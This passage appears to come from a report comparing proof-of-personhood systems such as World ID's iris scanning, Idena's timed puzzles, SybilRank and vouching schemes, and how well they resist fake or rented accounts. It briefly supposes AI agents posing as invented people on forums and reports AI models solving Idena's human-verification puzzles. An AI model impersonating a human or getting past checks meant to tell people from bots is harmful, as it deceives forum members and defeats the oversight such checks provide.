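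Several projects are trying to supplement personhood credentials with evidence from other people. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration for open-source software, the setting in which the Rathbun agent caused trouble. Two contributors, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and give each other signed digital statements confirming that they know each other and work on open-source projects. When Alice later asks for contributor access to a project called Hiero, she presents her personhood credential together with Bob's statement. An operator who rented a stranger's credential would also have to find a contributor willing to vouch for that stranger. The demonstration shows that the credential and statements can work together, but not how well they would resist someone trying to cheat.

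*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for a proof-of-personhood system to resist Sybil attacks and to keep a person's activities in different places unlinkable, then constructs efficient protocols that meet those definitions. Thiolliere (2026), a developer at the software company Parity, describes Humanity, a system still in development and testing for the Polkadot blockchain. Participants take part in a recurring "recognition game" and can then prove that they are one unique participant in a particular context without giving a legal identity.

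The lack of technical standards is another obstacle. Biometric Update's *Complexity, lack of standards holding back confidence in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* reports that university researchers and digital rights advocates doubt whether the proofs are ready for identity checks. Ide and Sharma point to the more basic difficulty that websites have little reason to accept a credential hardly anyone holds, and few organisations will issue one that hardly any website accepts. A forum that required a personhood credential today would exclude nearly all of its members along with most synthetic personas.

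## World ID and the iris scan

World ID is the best-known attempt to put something like a personhood credential into wide use. World, which launched in 2023 as Worldcoin, issues a World ID to anyone who has their eyes photographed by a device called the Orb and hasn't enrolled before. The Orb is built by Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded with Alex Blania. The project has also given its own cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who enrolled. World recognises returning applicants by their iris patterns, rather than by a document number as a government can, so people without documents can enrol too.

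### What happens at the Orb

The Orb is a sphere about the size of a soccer ball. Enrolment has six steps:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes and checks that a living person is in front of it.
2. Its software finds the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, and marks any parts that eyelids or lashes hide. It then unrolls the ring into a rectangle, which corrects for a wide or narrow pupil.
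3. Filters measure the pattern of light and dark at many points, and the software records the results as a string of 12,800 zeros and ones, called an *iris code*.
4. The Orb splits the code into pieces that mean nothing on their own and sends them to computers that different organisations run. Together these computers compare the code with every code already enrolled, and learn only whether any of them matches.
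5. If none does, they add the pieces to their database and World registers a credential for the person's phone.
6. The Orb sends the photographs to the phone in encrypted form and deletes its own copies.

From then on, the phone gives each site a different pseudonym and proves that the pseudonym belongs to someone on World's list, as Ana's phone did in the earlier example.

### Comparing two irises

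Two photographs of the same eye never give identical codes, because the focus, the light and the eyelids change. The software therefore calculates the share of bits that differ, known as the *Hamming distance*, and ignores any bit that is hidden in either photograph. Here are two invented codes of ten bits:

- First code: 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1
- Second code: 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1

Suppose an eyelash covers the last two positions in one photograph. Two of the other eight bits differ, the third and the sixth, so the distance is 2/8 = 0.25.

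WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, an older chapter of the project's white paper, gives typical distances between iris codes. Two codes from the same eye are generally less than 0.3 apart, and about 0.2 apart for photographs from different occasions. Codes from different eyes average 0.5 apart, because each bit is as likely to agree as to differ. A distance of 0.25 would count as a match. With only eight bits, such a match would be weak evidence, since two random codes come at least that close 14% of the time. Real codes are far longer. Their bits aren't independent, because neighbouring points on an iris resemble each other, but the spread that WorldDAO reports for different eyes is about what 1,100 coin tosses would produce, so a chance match at 0.25 is still very unlikely.

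People also tilt their heads, and according to *Quick Primer*, an introduction to iris recognition on the University of Cambridge's website, an eye can rotate by almost 15 degrees in its socket. The software therefore tries 31 small rotations of each code and keeps the closest match. Trying more rotations makes a close match by chance more likely, so the average distance between different eyes falls from 0.5 to 0.45. WorldDAO puts the probability that two different eyes have a distance below 0.38 at 1.6 in 10 million.

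### Why uniqueness gets harder with scale

A phone that unlocks with a face compares it with one stored record. World has to compare each newcomer with everybody. If two different people match by accident with probability *p*, and *N* people have enrolled, the newcomer's chance of a wrongful refusal is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx Np$$

where the approximation holds as long as *Np* is small. As an illustration, take one false match per billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer has about a 1.8% chance of being turned away as a duplicate, and World would already have turned away some 160,000 people on the way to 18 million. With a billion enrolled, the chance would be 63%. The opposite error, in which someone enrols twice without a match, doesn't become more likely as the database grows, because only one record in it belongs to that person.

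World's own error rates are much lower than one in a billion if it requires both eyes to match. The table uses WorldDAO's figure of 1.6 in 10 million for a single eye. For missed duplicates, it uses an early, cautious estimate from the same chapter that the system fails to recognise an eye once in 200 attempts.

| | A match on either eye counts | Both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people match | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 39 trillion |
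| A newcomer is wrongly refused, 18 million enrolled | 99.7% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| A newcomer is wrongly refused, a billion enrolled | Practically certain | 1 in 39,000 |
| A returning person gets a second ID | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100 |

WorldDAO concludes that enrolling billions of people requires the both-eyes rule, and gives its false match rate as 1 in 40 trillion. That figure appears to be the single-eye rate squared, which assumes that a false match on one eye doesn't make one on the other more likely. But *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes checking both eyes as extra protection against missed duplicates, which sounds more like the either-eye rule. At these error rates, the either-eye rule would by now refuse nearly everyone, so World must either use the both-eyes rule or have a much better algorithm than the one in the white paper.

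The evidence for such tiny error rates is also limited. World compared 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and made no mistakes. Even if every pair were an independent trial, this result would rule out only error rates above roughly 1 in 800,000, and the pairs are far from independent because they come from only 303 people. The figure of 1 in 40 trillion is an extrapolation from the shape of the distribution. WorldDAO acknowledges that the project needs larger and more diverse datasets.

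Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* suggests that eye disorders and alcohol, which widens the pupil, could cause false rejections. But in a search for duplicates, a distorted iris code makes a returning person look new, so they are more likely to get a second ID than to be rejected. People whose eyes don't photograph clearly enough to pass the Orb's quality check are probably most at risk of refusal.

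### How the codes are split

Until May 2024, World kept whole iris codes in a database. Anyone who stole it could have tested whether a particular person had enrolled, and people cannot change their irises after a leak. That month, the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the codes to a new system and deleted the old one.

The new system uses *secure multiparty computation*, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Bloemen and colleagues designed a version for three operators. The simplest method they discuss works roughly like this. To hide a bit whose value is 1, the Orb picks two random numbers, say 37 and 81, then chooses a third, 83, so that the total of 201 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. The first operator gets 37 and 81, the second 81 and 83, and the third 83 and 37. Each operator lacks one number, so none can tell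 whether the bit is 0 or 1.

The operators can still do arithmetic on what they hold. Suppose a second bit, also 1, becomes 12, 50 and 39. Adding these to the first three numbers gives 49, 131 and 122. Their total, 302, leaves a remainder of 2, which is the correct sum of the two bits, although no operator has seen either of them. Multiplication is harder because the operators have to exchange messages, so Bloemen and colleagues rewrite the number of differing bits between two codes *a* and *b* as

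$$\sum_i a_i+\sum_i b_i-2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

For the eight usable bits in the example above, this is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. The operators need to exchange messages only for the last term, and they can compute it for a whole code with the same traffic as one multiplication. For a search through a million codes, this cuts traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. In tests with eight powerful graphics processors per operator, the system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Checking a newcomer's two eyes in 31 positions against 18 million people takes about 1.1 billion comparisons, or a quarter of a second.

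Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators of a later version as the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean research university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs a computer in the network. That version also hides the masks marking eyelids and lashes, which the operators could previously read.

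The privacy of the codes depends on these operators staying independent, because in the three-operator design any two could rebuild every code by pooling their numbers. The design also assumes that operators follow the procedure, even if they are curious about the data. Bloemen and colleagues write that it could be adapted to withstand operators who cheat. The security firm Least Authority audited the software when the number of operators rose from two to three, and finished in November 2024, according to the firm's *World* (2024).

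A person who starts two enrolments at the same moment could get two credentials, even if every operator is honest. In the case described in *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), both searches can correctly find no match, and the system then issues both credentials unless it checks again before it finishes. World's published documents don't establish whether its system makes this second check.

The search can't distinguish a real iris from an invented one either. A random string of bits would match nobody, so someone who gained control of an Orb's software could enrol as many imaginary people as they liked.

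### What stays on the phone

Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) states that the Orb keeps its photographs only for the seconds it needs them, that the company retains nothing, and that "you alone have a copy of your personal data". This describes the photographs well, but it is true of the iris code only if the split pieces no longer count as personal data, which is both a legal and a technical question.

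The copy on the phone also allows a check that World calls Face Auth. The app takes a selfie and compares it with the Orb's photograph, so a thief who unlocks the phone would still need to match the owner's face. This comparison currently happens on the phone. BioBind cites two draft specifications from World for a different kind of check, which would send face images to a sealed-off part of a cloud server for matching, so users would have to trust that server with them.

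Deleting the photographs also makes the system harder to improve. A better algorithm produces codes that can't be compared with the old ones, and World can't recompute the old ones without the photographs. WorldDAO's solution is to keep both sets of codes and check every newcomer against each. People could also recompute their own codes from the copies of the photographs on their phones, or go back to an Orb.

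### Seventeen million people out of a billion

In 2021 the project expected to enrol a billion people by 2023. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* puts enrolment at about 17.9 million in April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. The total is under 2% of the goal and about a seventh of Reddit's average daily users, so a forum of Reddit's size that required World ID would shut out most of its members even if every holder joined.

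Larger numbers usually include people who have installed the app but never had their irises scanned by an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that World advertised 26.1 million IDs in April 2025, when only 12.35 million people had verified theirs. The other 13.75 million accounts provide no proof of who holds them. The number of verified people grew by about 45% in the following year, a respectable rate from a base far below World's plans.

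Tools for Humanity, which had employed more than 500 people, began laying off staff in June 2026. The news came out on the day OpenAI filed to go public, according to Gil's *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (2026). Tools for Humanity's head of information security and its chief legal and privacy officer had left in the preceding months, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Their departures are worrying because the company's business depends on biometric data.

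A new strategy followed within days. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes World's plan to charge the apps that use World ID, keep it free for individuals, and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea while cutting back in most other markets.

Most of the partnerships so far concern dating and business. Tinder users can show that a real person is behind their profile. DocuSign is testing World ID for electronic signatures, and World has a tool for reserving concert tickets for people rather than bots. Reddit has considered World ID for suspicious accounts. A World ID check doesn't always involve an iris scan. Axios lists three levels (a selfie, a government document and a visit to an Orb), and each company chooses which it requires. Only the Orb level searches for duplicate irises, so a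 forum that accepted selfies would get much weaker protection against one person with many accounts.

The Zoom version comes closest to checking who is present. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes how it compares the Orb's photograph on the user's phone with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge marks the participant as human for 24 hours, which an employer can extend to 30 days. A forum has no video, so its check would compare only the photograph and the selfie.

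The early customers are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. World's first partners for the Zoom product include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, which both have a financial interest in World's success. Bain's crypto arm bought WLD tokens in 2025, and Pantera led another token purchase in July 2026. World has since presented products for banks without naming a bank as a customer.

### Lending an ID to an agent with AgentKit

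In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent. World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* reports World's reasoning that websites that block automated traffic to keep out spam and attacks also block an assistant trying to book its owner a table.

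AgentKit works together with x402, a method that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed for agents to make small payments to websites. According to Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents*, a site can ask for proof of a person in addition to a payment or in place of one. Take a site that offers each person one free trial:

1. Ana authorises her agent to use her World ID.
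2. The agent asks for the trial, and the site asks for proof that a person is behind it.
3. The agent presents a zero-knowledge proof that leads back to one verified person without naming her.
4. The site sees that this person hasn't had a trial and grants it. If Ana sends nine more agents, the site can tell that they all act for the same person and refuse them.

Payments alone can't do this, since someone with enough money could pay for ten agents as easily as for one. A Web Bot Auth signature can't do it either, because it identifies only the company that runs the agent.

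A forum could use AgentKit to limit each person's automated posts, however many agents they run, but AgentKit would be a poor way to find synthetic personas. If a verified person has an agent pose as an invented war veteran, AgentKit would still confirm that a human with one World ID is behind the agent. If readers take "human-backed" to mean that a human wrote or approved each post, the label could even make the veteran more convincing.

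### Bought and rented IDs

The search for duplicates stops people from enrolling twice, but not from enrolling on behalf of a stranger. In May 2023, while World was still testing its system, crypto news sites reported that resellers in China were offering verified accounts for $30 or less, with eye scans from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. These asking prices, which predate World's current defences, are close to the invented price of $20 in the earlier table on credential lending. There seems to be no reliable public count of IDs controlled by someone other than the person enrolled.

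Face Auth makes it harder to sell a World ID outright, because the buyer doesn't have the seller's face. It helps only where an app asks for a selfie, and a seller who is paid regularly can take one whenever the buyer needs it. The seller can also return to an Orb, declare the ID lost and get a new one, which cancels the ID they sold. This risk discourages outright purchases more than rentals, because a renter pays only for as long as the ID works.

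World probably made the resale problem worse by paying people in its own tokens to enrol. Someone who enrols for the money, rather than to use World ID, may have no further use for the ID, so a reseller only has to offer a little more money to get it.

### Regulators' objections

The tokens have also caused much of World's legal trouble. Most privacy laws require people to consent freely before a company collects data about their bodies, and several authorities have decided that payment undermined that consent. The grounds given below for the decisions in Kenya, Hong Kong and the Philippines come from Torpey, those for Spain from the law firm Letslaw, and the requirements of the Bavarian order from the trade site ID Tech.

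| Place and date | What the authority did | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | The data protection agency suspended data collection, and the National Court upheld the decision | Poor information, data from minors, no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered an end to scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
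| Bavaria, December 2024 | The data protection authority required a proper deletion procedure, explicit consent for some processing, and the erasure of earlier iris codes | No sufficient legal basis for the earlier codes, and insecure storage |
| Kenya, May 2025 | The High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected in the country | WLD tokens had induced people to consent |
| Philippines, October 2025 | The National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order | Tokens were "undue influence", so consent was invalid |

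In March 2024, Portugal also ordered World to stop collecting data, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025. World has met resistance in Brazil and South Korea as well.

The Bavarian authority, BayLDA (2024), examined the system in the most detail, in an investigation that began before the 2023 launch. It reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for keeping iris codes as plain text until May 2024. World appealed. According to Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*, World replied that the findings concerned outdated technology, that it had stopped storing iris codes and deleted those it had, and that its protections go beyond what European law requires.

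Splitting the codes removes the most obvious danger, so it is a reasonable answer to the complaint about plain text, but it doesn't address the complaints from Kenya and the Philippines. How well World protects the result doesn't affect the consent of someone who agreed to a scan only because they needed the money. World could reply that medical trials also pay people, but trials tell participants about the risks and let them leave. The Spanish agency objected that Worldcoin gave people too little information and no way to withdraw.

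If World erases all of a person's iris data at their request, that person can enrol again and get a second ID. To prevent this, World has to keep enough data to recognise them, which means it hasn't erased everything. Better cryptography can't remove this conflict. World could keep the split pieces and argue that they no longer relate to an identifiable person, but their purpose is to recognise a particular person who returns. A regulator might accept a compromise, such as deleting the pieces after a waiting period, but people could then get a new ID once that period ended.

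Replacing the old database hasn't settled the matter in Europe, and Spain is now dealing with the newer system. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) records that the company's data protection officer wrote to the Spanish agency on 23 January 2026 about changes to its operations in Spain. Three weeks later, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, the agency formally warned that the scans could break European data protection law. PPC Land stresses that the warning was a precaution, not a fine or a finding that World had violated anything.

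### Getting to an Orb, and going back

Nobody can enrol from home. Axios reports that World wanted most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles to live within five to ten minutes of an Orb, and planned to bring an on-demand Orb delivery service to San Francisco after a trial in Argentina. Under the June strategy, World would build up a few cities first and let people use Orbs without staff. The nearest Orb may be a flight away for someone in a small town or in a country where World is cutting back, so a forum with members all over the world couldn't fairly require an Orb scan.

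According to Worldcoin's *Further Reading*, which covers World ID 2.0, someone who loses their ID along with their phone can return to an Orb, which cancels the old ID and issues a new one. They can do this once every 14 days. The system must therefore have some way to find the old ID from the person's eyes, even though websites can't see the connection.

As with Ana's lost phone, the new ID comes with new pseudonyms, which undo earlier bans. If a forum verified each account only once, a person who reset their ID at every opportunity could verify 27 accounts in a year by making 26 trips to an Orb. The documentation advises sites to ask for a new proof every 30 days. An extra account then loses its verified status at the end of the period, because the person has only one working ID to renew with. The documentation also advises keeping an email address or phone number as a second way to log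 in. That helps honest users reach their old accounts, but it gives the site one of the details that an anonymous credential was supposed to make unnecessary.

### One company and Sam Altman

World has published much of its code, outside organisations hold the split iris codes, and any app can integrate World ID. But a forum that accepts only Orb-level verification still depends on Tools for Humanity to build trustworthy Orbs and keep them within users' reach. Programmers can read the published code to see how an Orb should work, but they can't tell from it what software a particular Orb is running. If the company failed, people could probably go on using the IDs on their phones for a while, but newcomers and anyone who lost a phone would have no way to get one.

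Altman's position makes some people reluctant to grant that trust, because OpenAI's products make it easier to imitate people while World sells proof that someone is real. Torpey gives the example of Sora 2, OpenAI's video app, whose feed filled with realistic fake videos of Altman soon after its launch. Biometric Update mentions speculation in early 2026 that a social network proposed by OpenAI would use World's check. If it did, Altman would have a leading role in making the models, running the network where people encounter their output, and testing who counts as human there.

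World's product becomes more valuable as models get better at passing for people, so the interests of Altman's two companies align even if they don't coordinate. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, told Fortune that people understand they don't have to give their photographs to Altman or anyone else at World, and pointed to the open-source code. The design supports his claim about the photographs, but it doesn't address the objection to Altman's companies profiting from both AI impersonation and the system for verifying people.

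## Idena and other systems that need neither biometrics nor documents

World ID keeps people from enrolling twice by recognising their eyes, whereas Idena tries to do so by testing all its members at the same time, since nobody can sit many tests at once. Members prove they are human by solving picture puzzles. Idena is a blockchain, a record that its members' computers keep jointly, so it has no central issuer. It also asks for no personal data. Its developers, who described themselves as an anonymous group, started the project in October 2018 and launched the network in August 2019.

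### Puzzles at a fixed hour

An Idena puzzle, called a *flip*, shows the same four pictures in two different orders. One order tells a simple story, such as someone mixing flour into dough, frying it and getting pancakes. The other makes no sense. Members create the flips themselves from pairs of random words, and the right answer is whichever order a clear majority chooses. Membership works like this:

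1. A newcomer gets an invitation from a validated member, usually by asking in one of the project's chat groups. Each member has only a few.
2. Every one to three weeks, at 15:00 UTC, all members open the app. Idena warns that being one minute late can mean failing.
3. Each member has two minutes to solve six flips.
4. In a longer session afterwards, members settle the right answers and report bad flips.
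5. Members who pass keep their accounts until the next session. After four sessions, an account can reach the highest status, "human". One that keeps missing or failing sessions eventually loses its status altogether.

By Douceur's argument about Sybil attacks, a system must test everyone at once, and Idena does this using human attention instead of computing power. In the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, a defender of Idena estimates that a flip, one of its puzzles, takes 12 to 15 seconds. Six flips then take 72 to 90 of the 120 seconds allowed, leaving too little time for a second account. Someone twice as fast could manage two accounts, and occasionally perhaps a third. Idena's *Validated identities* accordingly calls the accounts "semi-unique".

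Members earn IDNA, the network's own currency, for passing the sessions and for running a *node*, a program that helps maintain the blockchain. The founders hoped this would become a small basic income, with equal rewards and one vote for each person. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locked 20% of what each account earned. Withdrawing this stake destroys the account, so a buyer had to worry that the seller would withdraw it after the sale.

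### How a few operators came to control thousands of accounts

The locked stake discouraged sales, but operators found they could pay people to keep coming back. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), the study of "puppeteers" cited earlier on credential lending, traces what happened from the launch to May 2022.

The first sign was groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. Then modified copies of Idena's app appeared that withheld the private key from the person solving the puzzles, so that person did not control the account. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency for attending the sessions or recruiting others. Idena added warnings to the puzzle screens, but the pools kept growing.

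In March 2021 Idena decided to bring the pools into the open. Accounts could now "delegate" to a pool, which ran one node for all of them and had one vote. Operators no longer needed anyone's private key to run a pool, and everyone could see its size. But pools also became more profitable. If *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* the rewards per account for the session and the node, *t* the cost of a person's time and *n* the cost of a node, the profit changed from

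$$a(c+m-t-n)\quad\text{to}\quad a(c+m-t)-n$$

Suppose a pool has 100 accounts that each earn $14 per session, and it pays $3 for each person's time and $2 for each node. If all the accounts share one node instead of having one each, the pool's profit rises from $900 to $1,098 per session, while someone with a single account saves nothing.

The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%, and the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%.

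| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on their own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts joined or closed in suspiciously close succession, which suggests that one person held their keys. Nearly all the pools also took earnings that accounts had made before joining, when the operator had provided no service. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so 23 operators ran the 31 pools. They controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest operators had 19% of the accounts.

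Pay explains much of this. A session took about 15 minutes including preparation, and the median reward was $14. At the study's estimated median Indonesian wage of $0.72 an hour, a session would cost an operator 18 cents. Keeping one person's account active for a year would cost $3 to $9 in wages at that rate, although recruits may well have asked for more. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that when a system pays people to prove they aren't bots, better-informed people have a reason to hire others and control them much as they would control bots. They expect the same to happen elsewhere. They think the trade in World IDs may be an earlier stage, in which operators buy accounts until stronger protections push them to rent people instead.

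Pool operators replied that they offered a service. Running a node and exchanging tokens for local money is a nuisance, and some members may have knowingly paid someone to do it. The blockchain records look the same for informed and uninformed members. The study infers that most were uninformed because nobody advertised such a service and hardly anyone complained about one. This evidence is weaker than the records showing who held the keys. For a forum the distinction matters little, because one operator would control hundreds of accounts either way.

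Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens. Bias in the project's favour is not much of a concern for their figures on pools, which reflect badly on it, but it is more of a concern for their statement that no bots created fake accounts during the period.

### Idena's new rules

Because each pool had only one vote, people outside the pools could still outvote them, and in May 2022 they changed the rules. Under Idena's *Premint, funding and vesting*, several of the rewards now depend on an account's stake raised to the power 0.9. If someone divides a stake *S* among *k* accounts, the total reward is proportional to

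$$k\left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^{0.9}=k^{0.1}\,S^{0.9}$$

The operator earns 100⁰·¹ ≈ 1.6 times as much with 100 accounts as with one, whereas equal rewards would have paid 100 times more. This greatly weakens the incentive to collect people. However, someone with ten times the stake now earns about eight times the reward, so Idena largely gave up paying everyone equally. Some rewards, such as those for creating flips, still don't depend on the stake.

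Idena also spreads the reward for an invitation over three sessions and locks the newcomer's share, which is lost if the newcomer drops out early. An inviter therefore earns more by choosing people who stay, but a puppeteer's paid recruits may stay too.

### Whether AI can solve the puzzles

*FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI on 11,674 flips from Idena's early sessions. In most of the tests, one model described each picture in words, and a second read the descriptions and chose the more sensible order. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 77.9% correct, and a combination of 15 models reached 85.2%. People had answered 95.3% correctly, though that score is inflated because the majority's choice defines the right answer.

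An account can reach "verified" status after two sessions (12 flips) if 75% of its answers are correct. "Human" status requires 92% correct answers over at least 24 flips. The table shows the chance of meeting each threshold, assuming every flip is equally hard and independent of the others.

| Solver | At least 9 of 12 correct | At least 23 of 24 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7% | 1 in 670,000 |
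| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 2% |
| 15 models combined | 91% | 11% |
| Average member | 99.8% | 69% |

Even these models, all from 2024 or earlier, would usually have become "verified", which is enough to earn rewards and vote. There seems to be no published test of newer models on flips, but GPT-6 Astra has finished a whole game of parody CAPTCHAs, so flips probably no longer keep current models out. The fixed hour does not stop software either, because an operator can run a thousand copies at once. Each copy would still need an invitation, so the invitations may now protect Idena more than the puzzles do.

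Idena's developers want to build an AI program into the app to detect patterns in flips. Their *Flip challenge* offers up to $55,000 in tokens for an open-source program that solves 71% to 80% of flips, and its page still listed no winner in February 2026. Plesner and colleagues reached 80.1% with five open models, but the contest requires the result to hold over three live sessions. In August 2022, Idena also added visual noise to the pictures to confuse image recognition. The study used flips from before this change, so the models might have done worse on noisy ones, as might people with poor eyesight.

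Idena has probably shrunk since its peak. It divides its blockchain into more parts as membership grows, and the number of parts fell from four in October 2021 to one in November 2022. According to Gitcoin's *IDENA* (2025), it was still active in March 2025, when it applied for a grant. But Human Passport, which combines different proofs that an account belongs to a person, no longer accepts proofs from Idena, according to its page *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

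### Counting friendships

Other systems, known as social-graph methods, analyze who knows whom. An operator can create a million accounts and make them all friends with each other, but every friendship with a real member needs that member's agreement. These methods therefore assume that only a few links connect fake accounts to real ones.

SybilRank, which Cao and colleagues published in 2012, starts from accounts known to be real and spreads trust from them through friendships. Suppose Bea, Carl, Dina and Emil are real and all friends with one another. Four fake accounts, F1 to F4, are also all friends with one another, and Emil has accepted a friend request from F1. The site's operators know that Bea is real and give her 36 points. In each round, every account divides all its points equally among its friends.

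- **Round 1:** Bea has three friends, so Carl, Dina and Emil get 12 points each.
- **Round 2:** Carl and Dina send 4 points to each of their three friends. Emil has four friends and sends 3 points to each, including F1.

The fakes now have 3 of the 36 points. The method stops after a few rounds, before the points spread everywhere. It then divides each account's points by its number of friends so that popular accounts don't gain an advantage. The fakes end up with the lowest scores.

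Now suppose that the fakes are likeable enough to make friends with real people. F2 befriends Bea, F3 befriends Carl and F4 befriends Dina, so each of the eight accounts has four friends.

| Account | Points with one real friendship | Points with four |
|---|---|---|
| Bea | 11 | 9 |
| Carl | 7 | 4.5 |
| Dina | 7 | 4.5 |
| Emil | 8 | 4.5 |
| F1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| F4 | 0 | 4.5 |

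Three of the fakes now score the same as Carl, Dina and Emil. F2 has no points only because it has just passed on the ones it got from Bea. The calculation is still correct, but the assumption it relies on no longer holds.

About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest on Tuenti, then a large Spanish social network, appeared to be fake. But its assumption that fake accounts struggle to befriend real people was already doubtful. In 2011 Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, and people accepted up to 80% of their friend requests, most readily when they already had friends in common. Those bots couldn't hold a conversation. A persona that remembers a member's exam and asks how it went should make friends more easily, though each friendship still takes time. Platforms can still use friendship links as one signal among several, but a real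 newcomer, or a small group who mostly know each other, may rank as low as a fake account.

### Vouching for newcomers

Members can also say outright that they believe someone is real. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews such "subjective" systems as an alternative to identity claims signed by trusted third parties.

BrightID builds a graph of people who have confirmed that they know each other. Newcomers without friends there have been able to meet existing members on video calls. The system depends on members connecting only with people they know and on the faces in those calls belonging to real people. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that AI deepfakes threaten this kind of check. BrightID doesn't require documents, but it must record members' relationships, which can be sensitive even without names.

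To join Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a video and a deposit, and at least one verified member has to vouch for them. Any verified member then has several days to challenge the application, and Kleros, an online court, decides any dispute. If a challenge succeeds, the challenger wins the deposit. Otherwise, the applicant gets it back.

This works only if enough people look for duplicates. Suppose the deposit is $50, one application in a hundred is fake, and checking each one takes five minutes. A challenger who spots every fake earns $50 for 500 minutes of work, or $6 an hour. If only one in a thousand is fake, the rate falls to 60 cents an hour. Fewer people then have a reason to check, so more fakes can get through. Checking is also hard because a challenger has to notice that the same face appeared in a video months earlier.

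Some people have run several profiles on Proof of Humanity, and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite evidence from one such case before Kleros. They also note that its governance has moved away from one vote per person. There seem to be no reliable recent figures for either system's active membership. Proof of Humanity is hard to class as a system without biometrics, since software could extract a face template from the videos.

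### Being in one place at one time

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, proposed *pseudonym parties*, which do in person what Idena does online. People gather at many places at the same hour. The organisers close the entrances, then give each person one anonymous token on the way out, without requiring a name. The token is valid until the next gathering. The method assumes that a person can be in only one place at a time, which no advance in AI will change. It also assumes that the organisers don't hand out extra tokens, which is harder to do if anyone can watch and count the crowd.

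Pseudonym parties have remained small. The local-currency project Encointer uses a version in which members meet in small groups, all at the same time. Attending takes much more effort than two minutes of puzzles, and the requirement excludes people who are ill, in prison, caring for someone or far from a meeting place. Puppeteers can still pay people to attend and hand over their tokens.

Ford has since worked on that problem. *Personhood*, a list of Ford's papers and talks that runs to July 2026, includes TRIP, a registration method for online voting. Voters register in a private booth and can leave with fake credentials as well as a real one, so a buyer can't tell whether a credential is real. This suits secret votes but would help a forum much less, because a buyer could test a credential by checking whether a post made with it appeared.

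### Invitations and small fees

Ordinary forums have used simpler methods for years. On Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, newcomers need an invitation, and anyone can see who invited whom. If moderators trace five fake accounts back to one member, they can question that member or remove the whole branch of accounts. The method assumes that members care about their standing. Unlike Idena, Lobsters doesn't pay for invitations, so members have less reason to invite strangers. But a persona that earns one invitation can invite others, and removing a branch may also remove real people.

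The forum MetaFilter has long charged new members a one-time fee of $5. A fee deters an operator only if an account is worth less to them than it costs. Creating 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000, far more than verifying them by phone, and the operator would have to pay again after every ban. The Zurich researchers' 34 accounts would have cost $170. The fee is about seven hours' pay for someone on the median Indonesian wage.

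### Privacy, effort and exclusion

| Method | What the user reveals | Effort | Who has most trouble joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idena | Regular attendance and public account records | Two minutes of puzzles every one to three weeks, at a fixed hour | Blind people, and those asleep, at work or without a steady connection |
| Friendship graph | Who their friends are | None beyond ordinary use | Newcomers and isolated groups |
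| BrightID | Who they know | Meeting people, sometimes by video | People who know no members |
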